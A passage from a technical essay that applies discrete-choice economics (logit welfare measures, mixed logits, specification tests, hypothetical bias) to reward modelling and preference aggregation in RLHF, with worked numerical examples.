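| A choice between both responses | 1.31 | 0.73 |

If the random part is taste, letting users choose is best. If it is error, users would be better off always receiving response 1, because they might choose the worse response.

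*Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) belongs to a tradition in economics that counts all unobserved variation as preference. Each person has a preference type, and welfare varies with the type. This assumption suits commuters, who live with their choices every day, better than it suits tired annotators. Asking annotators the same question twice, as described in an earlier section, shows how much of the variation lasts. A developer could count only the lasting part as welfare, though an answer that changes from day to day may reflect a change of mood rather than a mistake.

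Even if the random part is all taste, its distribution affects the welfare measure. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) derives the expected utility of the best option when the random part follows the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution. With two options, both distributions give the same choice probabilities and the same gain from choosing. With three equally good options, the gain over taking one at random is $\log 3 = 1.10$ under the Gumbel distribution but 0.98 under its mirror image. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't determine the value of a choice among three responses.

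### A copy that appears to add welfare

Suppose a traveller can choose between options with utilities of 1 and 0, and a planner adds an exact copy of the first. The logsum rises from 1.31 to $\log(2e + 1) = 1.86$, although the traveller has gained nothing. The logit gives the copy its own random term, so the model counts the copy as another chance of a good match. The UK Department for Transport's *Peer review of multi-modal appraisal methodology* (2023) warns that logit models have significant problems when planners introduce new alternatives. A nested logit avoids this double counting if the analyst puts the copies in the same nest.

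The same error could mislead a developer who used the logsum to evaluate a chatbot that shows several drafts. A set containing response 2 and ten paraphrases of response 1 would score 3.34, compared with 1.31 for a set with one response of each kind.

The weighted logsum from policy training doesn't have this fault. If the reference policy divides response 1's probability equally between two wordings with the same reward, their weights of 0.25 each add up to the original 0.5, so the total doesn't change. Near-duplicates can still distort the rewards themselves, as they did for the Borda count.

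### The value of personalising

Because the logsum is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that when people's tastes differ, the mean of their logsums is higher than the logsum of their mean utilities. Suppose half the users have utilities of 2 and 0 for two responses, and the other half have 0 and 2. Each user's logsum is $\log(e^2 + 1) = 2.13$. Both responses have a mean utility of 1, and the logsum of these means is $\log(2e) = 1.69$. A planner who replaced the users with one average person would therefore undervalue their freedom to choose by 0.43.

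In policy training, this gap is exactly the value of personalisation, measured by the training objective. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives the responses equal probability, a separate policy for each group reaches an optimal value of 1.43. The best single policy for average utility reaches 1.00. In general, the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{u_i(y)/\beta}\Big] - \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar u(y)/\beta} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big(u_i(y) - \bar u(y)\big)\Big]$$

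where $u_i$ is user $i$'s utility, $\bar u$ is average utility and $\pi^*$ is the best single policy. The approximation holds when disagreement is small compared with $\beta$. In the example it gives 0.50, not far from 0.43. A developer can therefore get a rough idea of whether personalising is worthwhile from the variance of tastes, without training a policy for each group.

Leaving out the penalty, users' own utility averages 1 if everyone gets the same response, whichever response it is. Always giving users their group's favourite raises the average to 2, but the developer has to know each user's group. If the system identified the right group only 89% of the time, the average would fall to 1.78. Letting users choose gives an average of 2.13 if the random part of utility is taste. The developer needs no information about users for this, but users have to read both responses.

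### What the missing price does

All these sums treat one unit of utility as worth the same to everyone. In a logit model without a price term, each annotator's utilities are measured in units of that annotator's own noise, so averaging them gives more weight to annotators who choose consistently.

Suppose Ada would pay €1 to get a long response instead of a short one, while Ben would pay €2 to get the short one. A euro gives each of them one unit of utility, but Ada's noise scale is 1 and Ben's is 4. Their logit utilities for the long response are therefore +1 and −0.5. The average of these favours the long response by 0.25, but their average willingness to pay favours the short one by €0.50. If the survey had included prices, their price coefficients would have been 1 and 0.25 in size, and dividing their logit utilities by these would have given the correct +€1 and −€2.

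The missing zero point is a smaller problem. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) shows that adding a constant to every utility changes the level of consumer surplus but not the difference in surplus between two policies with the same demand. Percentage changes do depend on the constant. A developer can therefore say that one system provides 0.3 units more utility than another, but not that it provides 10% more.

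Comparisons between people aren't neutral even when there is a price. An extra euro usually matters less to a rich person, who will therefore pay more for the same improvement, so adding up willingness to pay gives the rich more influence. MTC, the transport planning agency for the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids this by converting logsums to hours and valuing an hour equally for all income groups. It acknowledges the implied judgement that access to destinations is worth the same to everyone.

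### Possible anchors

**Payments.** A developer could add money to the comparison, for example by offering an annotator response 1 with a bonus of 20 cents or response 2 without it. If $d$ is the difference in features between the responses and $b$ the bonus, a willingness-to-pay model gives response 1 a probability of

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_i\, (m_i \cdot d + b)\big)$$

where $m_i$ is what annotator $i$ would pay for a unit of each feature. The noise affects only $\alpha_i$, so $m_i$ is in money from the start. Auction theory relies on similar quasi-linear utilities, the value of an item minus the payment, as An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe. They also discuss the difficulty of making truthful bidding each person's best strategy. Training methods that penalise the gain from lying can underestimate that gain. For annotators there is a more basic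 problem, which is that the answer to a stranger's question may be worth nothing to them. Payments would tell a developer more if the people making the comparisons were going to use the answers.

**Waiting time.** Chatbot users already wait for answers, so a developer could let them choose between a better answer after 30 seconds and a worse one now. Dividing estimated utilities by the coefficient on waiting time would express preferences in seconds. Everybody has the same number of hours in a day, which makes time a more equal measure than money, but waiting is worse for somebody in a hurry. The UK Department for Transport prefers evidence from real trade-offs between time and money but finds good data hard to collect, and it bases its current values of time on stated preferences.

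A common outside option, such as getting no answer, could provide a shared zero but not a shared unit. To set the unit, the developer needs a second reference point, perhaps a standard answer, and has to assume that everyone gains equally in going from no answer to the standard one. But somebody who urgently needs the information gains more than somebody who is just curious. The estimate also becomes unstable for people who barely distinguish between the two reference points, because the developer has to divide by the estimated difference in utility between those points, which is close to zero.

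Ratings are the easiest anchor to obtain, and some datasets already include them. They give a common unit only if a rise from 60 to 80 represents the same improvement for everyone. Correcting for each person's rating range, as *PEBS* does, can erase real differences in how much people care.

### Average utility and its defenders

Even with a common unit, a developer still has to choose a rule for combining people's utilities. The best-known argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued for equal ones by imagining an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society.

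Critics such as Amartya Sen object that a utility function describing a person's choices between gambles need not measure that person's welfare. Reward learning faces a further problem, because logit utilities come from how often people choose each response, not from choices between gambles. Researchers could address this second problem by asking annotators to choose between response 1 for certain and an even chance of response 2 or 3. Such a gamble is also closer to what a language model's policy offers its users.

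Shirali and colleagues argue from what the data can identify. They require a rule to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such rule that combines only people's rewards for the response in question must be a weighted sum of those rewards plus a constant. This excludes maximising the lowest group's utility (max-min) and maximising the product of utilities (Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning).

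An example shows why max-min fails. Suppose response 1 gives groups A and B utilities of 3 and 1, and response 2 gives them 2 and 1.5. The lowest utility is 1 for response 1 and 1.5 for response 2, so max-min picks response 2. Adding 5 to both of group B's utilities changes none of that group's choices, but the lowest utilities become 3 and 2, so max-min now picks response 1. The average utility is 0.25 higher for response 1 in both cases.

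However, the theorem assumes that everyone's noise is known and equal. If group B's unit could vary too, the average would fail the same test. Multiplying both group B's utilities and its noise by 4 would leave its choices unchanged but make response 2 better on average. The theorem supports averaging once the developer has a common unit, but it doesn't provide one.

### Protecting the worst-off group

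Max-min appeals to people who think that a system should serve its least satisfied users as well as possible. It is the rule behind *MaxMin-RLHF*, which an earlier section mentioned. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret. The regret of group $k$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

where $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy for that group. A constant added to the group's rewards appears in both terms and cancels, so this rule needs no common zero, though it still needs a common unit.

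The practical algorithm starts with the groups found by EM-DPO and gives them equal weights. It trains a policy by DPO on the weighted comparisons for a few batches, calculates each group's regret, and multiplicatively increases the weights of groups with high regret. It then repeats these steps with the new weights. Each round still fits one policy to pooled choice shares, so strength of preference affects the result only through the weights.

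The earlier example with two groups shows how much the rules can differ. A majority of 70% favours response 1 by 1 unit, and the other 30% favour response 2 by 5 units. If the policy gives response 1 with probability $p$, the majority's regret is $1 - p$ and the minority's is $5p$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when $p = 1/6$. The table ignores the KL penalty.

| Rule | Probability of response 1 | What it needs beyond choice shares |
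|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0 | A common unit |
| Min-max regret | 1/6 | Groups and a common unit |
| Max-min, with each group's preferred response at zero | 1/6 | Groups, a common unit and a common zero |
| Max-min, with each group's other response at zero | 5/6 | Groups, a common unit and a common zero |
| Borda count | 1 | Nothing, but it depends on the mix of responses |
| Nash learning | 1 | Nothing |

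The two versions of max-min lead to opposite recommendations although they describe the same choices. Neither max-min nor min-max regret depends on group size, so the answers would be the same if the minority were 3% of users. That protects small groups with strong needs, but it also gives a handful of misclassified annotators as much influence as everyone else.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

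Some people defend the Borda count because they value broad acceptability. Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2024) drops the reward model and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Without a KL limit, that policy is the maximal lottery.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly such rules can serve average utility. A rule's distortion is the highest attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the rule produces with unlimited comparisons, taken for the worst-case population, so the best possible value is 1. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same scale $\lambda$, so a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda[u(x) - u(y)])$.

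The distortion depends on how much the logistic curve, which has a slope of $\lambda/4$ at zero, flattens for strong preferences:

$$D = \frac{\lambda/4}{\sigma(\lambda) - 1/2} = \frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

No rule can guarantee a lower distortion than $D$ if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a small minority that values one response at 1 and the others at 0, and a majority that values only the others, and only slightly. For example, if $\lambda = 10$, the minority is 4.8% of people, and the majority values each of the other responses at 0.01, then choices split evenly between any two responses. The data therefore can't show which response the minority values, even though that response's average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other.

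Nash learning achieves this bound. For utilities between 0 and 1, two straight lines enclose the logistic curve, which gives

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \big(\sigma(\lambda) - \tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y)$$

Now suppose we draw $x$ from the Nash policy and $y$ from the permitted policy with the highest average utility. No permitted policy beats the Nash policy on average, so the left side averages at least zero, and therefore the right side does too. Rearranging the right side shows that the best permitted policy's average utility is at most $D$ times the Nash policy's. The proof works for any KL limit and any mix of compared responses.

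| Scale $\lambda$ | Correct choices at the largest possible difference | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bound for Borda applies without a KL limit. Borda's true worst case is higher than $D$ and grows at least as fast as $\lambda$, about twice the rate for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues point out that this also applies to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a pooled logit.

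With a KL limit, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can grow exponentially with $\lambda$. In a version of their example with $\lambda = 10$, one person in 5,000 assigns utility 1 to response 2 and 0 to the others. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to response 1, 0 to response 2 and 1 to response 3. Nearly all comparisons involve response 3, which beats the other two almost every time. Response 2 beats response 3 slightly more often than response 1 does, because of the few people who value it, and so gets a higher reward than response 1. This is harmless if the policy can switch to response 3. But if the reference policy almost never writes response 3, the KL limit leaves a choice between the other two, and RLHF picks response 2, whose average utility is about 1/500 of response 1's.

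That example works only if responses 1 and 2 make up less than one in 10,000 of the compared responses but almost all of the reference policy's output. In practice, the compared responses often come from the reference policy or a similar model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same.

A low distortion is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. In their units, the 70/30 example has $\lambda = 5$. The majority values response 1 at 0.2 and response 2 at 0, and the minority values them at 0 and 1. Nash learning picks response 1, which has an average utility of 0.14, over response 2, which has 0.30. Its distortion is 2.14, within the guaranteed 2.53, even though it picked the worse response. If the majority's utilities were 1 and 0.8 instead, all the choices would be the same, but the averages would be 0.70 and 0.86 and the distortion only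 1.23. A ratio of utilities depends on where zero is, which we can't learn from the comparisons.

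## Checking the fitted model before training on it

Policy training searches for the responses that a reward model scores highest, so errors in the model do much less harm if they are found before training starts. Measuring accuracy on new comparisons misses some of the worst errors. In the 70/30 example, the pooled logit predicts the share of marks exactly but still gives the higher score to the response with the lower average utility. A developer therefore needs some checks in which the true utilities are known, and others based on choices that people made for their own purposes.

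### Simulated annotators with known tastes

A developer knows everybody's true utilities only in a simulation. A recovery test works as follows.

1. Keep the real prompts, the real response pairs and the real number of comparisons per annotator.
2. Give each simulated annotator a set of coefficients, and calculate the average utility of every response.
3. Draw each annotator's choices from a logit with those coefficients.
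4. Fit the planned model to these choices and compare its rewards with average utility.
5. Repeat with other populations, including some that break the model's assumptions.

One population should have no disagreement, to test whether the model finds groups that don't exist. Another should have a minority with much stronger preferences than the majority, since methods that assume symmetric disagreement fail in that case.

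Keeping the real pairs matters, because a method can pass on convenient data and fail on the data the developer has. *Investigating the distribution of the value of travel time savings* (Fosgerau, 2004) estimated how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. In simulations with 2,000 choices each, the method recovered four differently shaped distributions almost everywhere, but the simulated prices of an hour covered nearly all of the simulated values. In the Danish survey the paper then analysed, 13% of respondents still chose the faster trip at the highest price, so the data could not show how much more they would have paid.

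Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments on reward models, varying the number of annotations, how noisy they were and how responses were paired. A developer worried about disagreement would also vary the annotators' tastes.

Another test is to deliberately corrupt real labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between winners and losers halved at a swap rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

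Wu concludes that accuracy hides damage to the reward, but some shrinkage of reward gaps is harmless. Swapping a share $c$ of labels at random changes a choice probability from $p$ to $c + (1-2c)\,p$, which stays on the same side of 50% as long as $c$ is below one half, so the ranking survives. With a sixth of labels swapped, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.1 even with unlimited data, but a weaker KL penalty can offset much of the change. Swaps that follow a pattern, such as always favouring the longer response, could change the ranking itself.

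### New comparisons and new annotators

A developer can hold out some of each annotator's comparisons to test how well the model has learned those annotators' tastes, or hold out some annotators entirely to test how well it has learned the tastes of the population that new users come from.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose half the annotators have a coefficient of 2 on length and half have −2. A model that has seen enough of an annotator's choices can predict the next one correctly 88% of the time, but it can do no better than 50% for a new annotator. Revelt and Train found a smaller gap among the electricity customers they studied.

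Modelling tastes can be worthwhile even if accuracy for new annotators is only 50%. The pooled logit has the same accuracy but is much worse at predicting a new annotator's whole series of choices. For ten comparisons that each differ by one unit of length, the pooled logit's log-likelihood is −6.9 per annotator, while the correct mixture averages −4.3. Under the mixture, a person who picks the longer response once is likely to do so again. Developers should therefore score the joint probability of each held-out annotator's choices as well as the accuracy of single predictions.

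Prompts need to be held out too. If the same prompt appears in both the training and test data, the model may only have learned which answers to that prompt people like.

Annotators' inconsistency also limits how accurate a reward model can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. An annotator who picks the favoured response with probability $p$ gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p = 0.8$. The best possible average accuracy is therefore 80%, or less if $p$ varies between comparisons. A reward model that predicted 78% of these choices would be close to this limit, although the small sample makes the limit uncertain by several points.

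### Testing for differences in taste that the model has missed

Likelihoods and information criteria show whether a richer model is worth its extra parameters. McFadden and Train's study of car choices is an example. The AIC and BIC in this table are calculated from their log-likelihoods and sample of 4,654 respondents.

| Model of car choice | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
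| One logit for everybody | 21 | −7,391.8 | 14,826 | 14,961 |
| Mixed logit, 4 varying coefficients | 25 | −7,375.3 | 14,801 | 14,962 |
| Mixed logit, 6 varying coefficients | 27 | −7,358.9 | 14,772 | 14,946 |

Earlier researchers had found the four varying coefficients by fitting many mixed logits and comparing them. Their model was no better than a single logit by BIC. McFadden and Train found the other two varying coefficients with a test that needs only ordinary logits.

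1. Fit a single logit and calculate its predicted probability $p_j$ for every option.
2. For each feature $t$, calculate the average $\bar x_t = \sum_j p_j x_{jt}$ over the options on offer.
3. Create an artificial variable $z_{jt} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{jt} - \bar x_t)^2$ for each option.
4. Fit the logit again with the artificial variables included, and double the rise in log-likelihood. If tastes don't vary, this follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per artificial variable, provided that none duplicates a variable already in the model.

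The artificial variable is large for options with an unusual value of a feature. If people value the feature differently, these options are chosen more often than a single logit predicts, because some people like them a lot. When these differences in taste are small, the variable's coefficient is approximately their variance.

Adding 12 artificial variables raised the log-likelihood of the car model from −7,391.8 to −7,356.6. The test statistic is twice that increase, 70.4, far above the 5% critical value of 21.0. Six of the variables had absolute t-statistics above one, and these gave the six varying coefficients in the table. Pardoe (2007), in *RPL/ML McFadden/Train specification test*, posted short code that approximately reproduces the result.

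The test is less useful for pairs. If two responses differ by $d$ on a feature and the pooled logit gives response 1 a probability of $p$, their artificial variables differ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 d^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 d^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2\,(1 - 2p)$$

This is zero when $p$ is one half. The annotators with coefficients of 2 and −2 on length split every pair evenly, so the test can't detect them. The test can work when tastes are lopsided. If half the annotators have a coefficient of 3 and half have −1, the longer response wins 61% of marks at a length difference of one unit and 56% at two. The artificial variable picks up this decline, because a logit predicts that the majority grows with the difference.

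Three-way choices reveal the opposite tastes. For responses with length scores of 1, 0 and −1, the artificial variable is ½, 0 and ½, and the medium response wins 12% of choices instead of a third. About 30 choices would usually be enough to reject a single logit. But here the variable is half the square of length, so the same result would appear if everybody disliked medium-length responses. Pairwise choices distinguish the two explanations, because a response that everybody dislikes would also lose in pairs.

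In McFadden and Train's simulations, with 1,000 choices among three options, the test often missed real differences in taste. When tastes varied for one variable, it detected the variation in only 15.6% of samples at the 10% significance level. When half the simulated people cared only about one variable and half only about the other, it detected the difference in 52.4%. McFadden and Train give a similar test for whether a mixed logit needs more varying coefficients, and advise using a lenient significance level. A reward model has too many features to test them all, so a developer could start with a few named ones, such as length, formatting and the number of caveats.

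### Calibration by group

A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance, annotators choose that response about 70% of the time. A pooled logit can be calibrated overall but predict the wrong probabilities for every individual annotator, as it does when half the population is like Ada and half is like Ben.

To find such errors, a developer can sort held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compare predictions with actual choices separately for each language, age group or type of user. If a bin has 100 comparisons from one group, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only gaps of 10 points or more can be distinguished from noise. MixDPO achieved larger reward margins for every group, but this doesn't show that its predicted probabilities match how often annotators make each choice.

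In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators guess how many people out of ten would choose each response in 150 pairs from six datasets, and compared the guesses with a widely used reward model's predictions. The predictions differed from the guesses by an average of 16 percentage points for prompts with one correct answer and 26 points for prompts with several. The correlations were 0.80 and 0.57 respectively, and only 0.47 for pairs from PRISM.

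They then retrained the model to predict smaller gaps where ten simulated votes from another language model disagreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and to 0.66 for PRISM. The sample was small, and guesses about other people aren't measured shares. Correlation can also be high when calibration is poor, since predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% correlate perfectly with true shares of 20%, 50% and 80%.

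### Equal fit and different welfare

Fosgerau's Danish data show how little we can learn about averages from a good fit. The data, which Hess and Rose later used to study scale, record choices between a faster, more expensive car trip and a slower, cheaper one. Fosgerau fitted 16 distributions for the value of an hour of travel time. The table gives the five that fitted best, plus the lognormal.

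| Distribution | Log-likelihood | Mean value of an hour (Danish kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-triangular | −10,746.7 | 59 |
| Johnson SB | −10,748.6 | 96 |
| Gamma | −10,748.7 | 71 |
| Beta | −10,748.7 | 71 |
| Log-Johnson SB | −10,748.8 | 70 |
| Lognormal | −10,760.6 | 251 |

The five best-fitting distributions have log-likelihoods within about 2 points of each other, but the highest mean value of an hour is 60% above the lowest. A road that saved a million hours a year and cost 80 million kroner a year would be worth building under the Johnson SB distribution but not under the other four. The distributions differ mainly above 201 kroner an hour, the highest price in the survey. When Fosgerau added income, trip length and other variables, the preferred model gave a mean of 89 kroner, while an ordinary logit gave 28.

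*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found a similar result for rankings in about 137,000 votes by French users comparing chatbots on Compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. Adding length and language measures to a logit that already controlled for formatting raised its accuracy only from 63.5% to 64.2%. But the full set of controls moved 36 of 116 language models by at least ten places relative to the uncontrolled ranking. Benchmarks of ability didn't show that the adjusted ranking was better, and the paper recommends publishing both rankings.

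Policy training makes this problem worse. A transport planner can try to stay within the range of prices in the survey, but training pushes the policy toward extreme responses. The remedy in transport was better data. *Catching the Tail* (Börjesson, Fosgerau and Algers, 2012) used a similar survey in Sweden but roughly doubled the highest price, to €50 an hour, which revealed almost the whole distribution. About 90% of the distribution lay below €25.

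The equivalent for annotators is to make the preferred response progressively worse in some other respect until they switch. A low-income applicant who wants to hear about the Pell Grant might still choose an answer that mentions it even if that answer is badly written or twice as long as the other. If several models still fit about equally well, the developer can compare their average utilities and collect more data on the responses they rank differently.

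### Attraction, compromise and regret

A mixed logit allows any variety of tastes, but it assumes that each person has a fixed utility for every response. Adding a response therefore can't raise the share of people who choose an existing one, since anyone who picks a response from three would also pick it from two. Some behaviour breaks this rule, and no mixture of utilities can fit it.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two classic cases from marketing. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. In the compromise effect, they become more likely to choose an option when a new one makes it the middle choice. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, one group split evenly between a cheap camera and a more expensive one. In another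 group, which could also choose a third, much more expensive model, 57% chose the middle camera and 22% the cheapest.

The rise from 50% to 57% could be chance, but among people who chose one of the original two cameras, the share who chose the middle one rose from 50% to 72%. A mixture could explain just the second change if most of the people who chose the expensive camera would otherwise have chosen the cheap one, but that seems unlikely.

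*DeepHalo* (2026), a neural network model of choice, adds terms to each option's utility that depend on the other options in the set $S$:

$$U_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

A decoy $k$ that helps option $j$ makes $v_j(\{k\})$ positive. A compromise effect makes $v_j(\{k,l\})$ positive when $k$ and $l$ are the extremes. A chatbot user who receives one response sees no alternatives, so a developer would want to train on $v_j$ alone.

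Compromise effects can also hide differences in taste. If some annotators have a coefficient of 2 on length and others have −2, the medium response's low share is the evidence that their tastes differ. But if being in the middle added 1.3 to that response's utility, each of the three responses would get a third of the choices, just as if nobody cared about length.

Regret produces the same kind of pattern. In a model that Caspar Chorus proposed for travel choices in 2010, people minimise

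$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_m \log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta_m (x_{jm} - x_{im})}\big)$$

where $x_{im}$ is option $i$'s score on attribute $m$. Falling behind another option on an attribute hurts more than leading on it helps. With two options, $\log(1+e^a) - \log(1+e^{-a}) = a$, so the difference in regret is $\sum_m \beta_m (x_{1m} - x_{2m})$ and the model is an ordinary logit. Pairs can't distinguish regret from utility. With three responses scoring (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1) on accuracy and brevity, and weights of 1, every pair ties but the middle response wins 48% of three-way choices.

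Reward learning researchers use "regret" differently, to mean how far a behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught people the true reward in a simple task, then varied the on-screen information or the question's wording to steer them towards judging by regret or by reward collected. A developer who knows which rule annotators follow can fit the matching model.

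AI annotators also show context effects. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to classification questions put to Jev, an AI decision model. An off-topic option that received at most 0.1% of the probability still shifted the log-odds between the original two options by about 0.2. This effect is real but small, only slightly larger than the shift of about 0.16 from repeating an identical question.

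*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested several language models for strong stochastic transitivity. If response 1 beats 2 with probability 60% and 2 beats 3 with probability 70%, this condition requires 1 to beat 3 with probability at least 70%. Nearly every combination of model and dataset failed. These failures rule out a single ranking with independent noise, which is what a pooled logit fitted to AI-written labels assumes. The paper also treats them as evidence against all random utility models, but this is too broad, because a population of three groups with cyclical majorities fails the condition even though every member has fixed utilities.

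### Ignored attributes and reference points

Some respondents seem to look at only one attribute, such as price. Transport researchers use the term "non-traders" for people who always choose the cheaper trip or always choose the faster one, and many have dropped them from the data. Börjesson and colleagues found that a wider range of prices almost eliminated non-traders. The 13% of Danes who always seemed to pay for speed were probably never shown a price they found too high. The comparison was between different people in two countries, but Norwegian data with similar prices gave the same result.

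An annotator who always picks the longer response may care about length or may be saving effort. Including pairs in which the longer response is plainly wrong would help to tell which. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows why ordinary pairs can't separate these explanations. About 66% of human annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better outputs was associated with length, assuming that length helps a good output as much as shortness hurts it. This figure doesn't show how much was bias, because the better outputs were usually longer.

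People also judge options against what they already have. Travellers demand more money to accept a slower trip than they would pay for a faster one, and the gap is usually too large for their incomes to explain. Börjesson and colleagues assume that this effect raises the value of losses and lowers the value of gains by the same factor, so they remove it by taking the geometric mean of the two values. If somebody would pay €5 to save an hour and demand €20 to lose one, the value without a reference point is €10. Annotators may show a similar bias when one response is labelled as the current version or is a revision of their own text.

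### Order, fatigue and unstable answers

Response order is the easiest influence to remove, because it can be randomised. In the French arena, the model in the first position won 49.94% of votes, so position made no detectable difference. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which collected workers' ratings of AI output, showed responses in a fixed order in part of its data and used a randomised part to estimate a correction. Without the randomised part, an effect of position would have looked like a difference in quality between models, because each model always appeared in the same position.

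Fatigue can lower an annotator's consistency or change what the annotator wants. Swait and Louviere's test, applied to the first and second halves of each session, can separate the two. Lower consistency does little harm if every pair is equally likely to appear early or late. A change in taste is more serious. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the average choice probability as

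$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x, y \mid s) - r(x, y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

where $s$ is the annotator's state, such as strain after reading distressing material. If most annotators work under the same strain, hiring more of them doesn't remove its effect. The paper proposes a way to look for this bias but has no data on how large it is. A model that let coefficients change during a session could fit such choices, but the developer would still have to decide whether rested or strained annotators' preferences should count.

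Some answers may not reflect stable preferences. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they noticed the swap only 9% of the time. The low rate may partly reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text, and some explanations still matched the original choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports more direct evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm, where the typical annotator scored similar prompts inconsistently. Repeating some comparisons is a practical way to check whether annotators are consistent.

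### Survey choices and real ones

Even a model that passes all these checks may describe only how people behave in surveys. Economists call the difference between stated and real valuations hypothetical bias. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues found that in the median study, people stated values 1.35 times what they actually paid. In transport the error can go the other way, so no single correction factor would suit both cases. David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reported in 2005 that Californian drivers' real choices between free and tolled lanes implied values of time about twice as high as their survey answers did.

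The usual remedy is to estimate both kinds of data together, a method that Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed around 1990. In a choice between two options, it looks like this:

$$P_{\text{real}} = \sigma\big(w \cdot d + a \cdot s\big), \qquad P_{\text{survey}} = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(w \cdot d) + b \cdot q\big)$$

Real choices and survey answers share the same tastes $w$ for the feature differences $d$. The survey has its own scale $\lambda$, because people may choose more or less consistently on a form than in life. The variables $s$, such as habit, affect only real choices, and the variables $q$, such as position on the page, affect only survey answers. Surveys add data on combinations of features that nobody meets in practice. Forecasts use the scale set by real choices.

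The method works only if annotators and users share at least some tastes, which Swait and Louviere's test can check. Suppose annotators' coefficients are 1 on accuracy and 0.6 on length, while users' real choices give 0.5 and −0.1. No single $\lambda$ fits both coefficients. A developer could treat only the accuracy coefficient as common to both groups and estimate the length coefficient from users' choices.

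### What AI users' behaviour reveals

Chatbot users don't pay fares, but some of their actions have consequences for them. The table gives ways a developer might interpret those actions.

| Behaviour | What it may reveal | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one of two drafts | A preference between responses the user needs | Users may not read both |
| Asking for another response | Dissatisfaction with the first | Satisfied users never see a second one |
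| Editing a response before using it | Which parts were wrong or unsuitable | Errors that the user misses stay in |
| Returning to the product | Overall value compared with other products | Habit, price, and flattery that users enjoy |

A user's choice between two drafts fits the random utility model best, provided the developer randomizes which users see two drafts and the order of the drafts. Regenerated responses come only from users who disliked the first attempt, so a logit fitted to them would describe only those users. Retention is even harder to use because it reflects many responses at once, and the developer can't tell which of them mattered. Randomly assigning users to different policies would at least show which policy retains more of them.

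The French arena illustrates the selection problem. Its users bring their own questions, which makes their votes more realistic than most annotation, although they give up nothing by voting. Bold text was less strongly associated with winning in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that users decide whether to continue, so the two kinds of conversation may involve different people and different questions. The difference therefore doesn't establish that people who read more care less about formatting.

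Real choices also reflect only what users can perceive. Someone who acts on a confident but mistaken medical answer may keep it, leave it unedited and come back the next day. For such responses, a developer needs evidence of the outcome, or an expert's judgement, to correct the utilities that users' choices imply.
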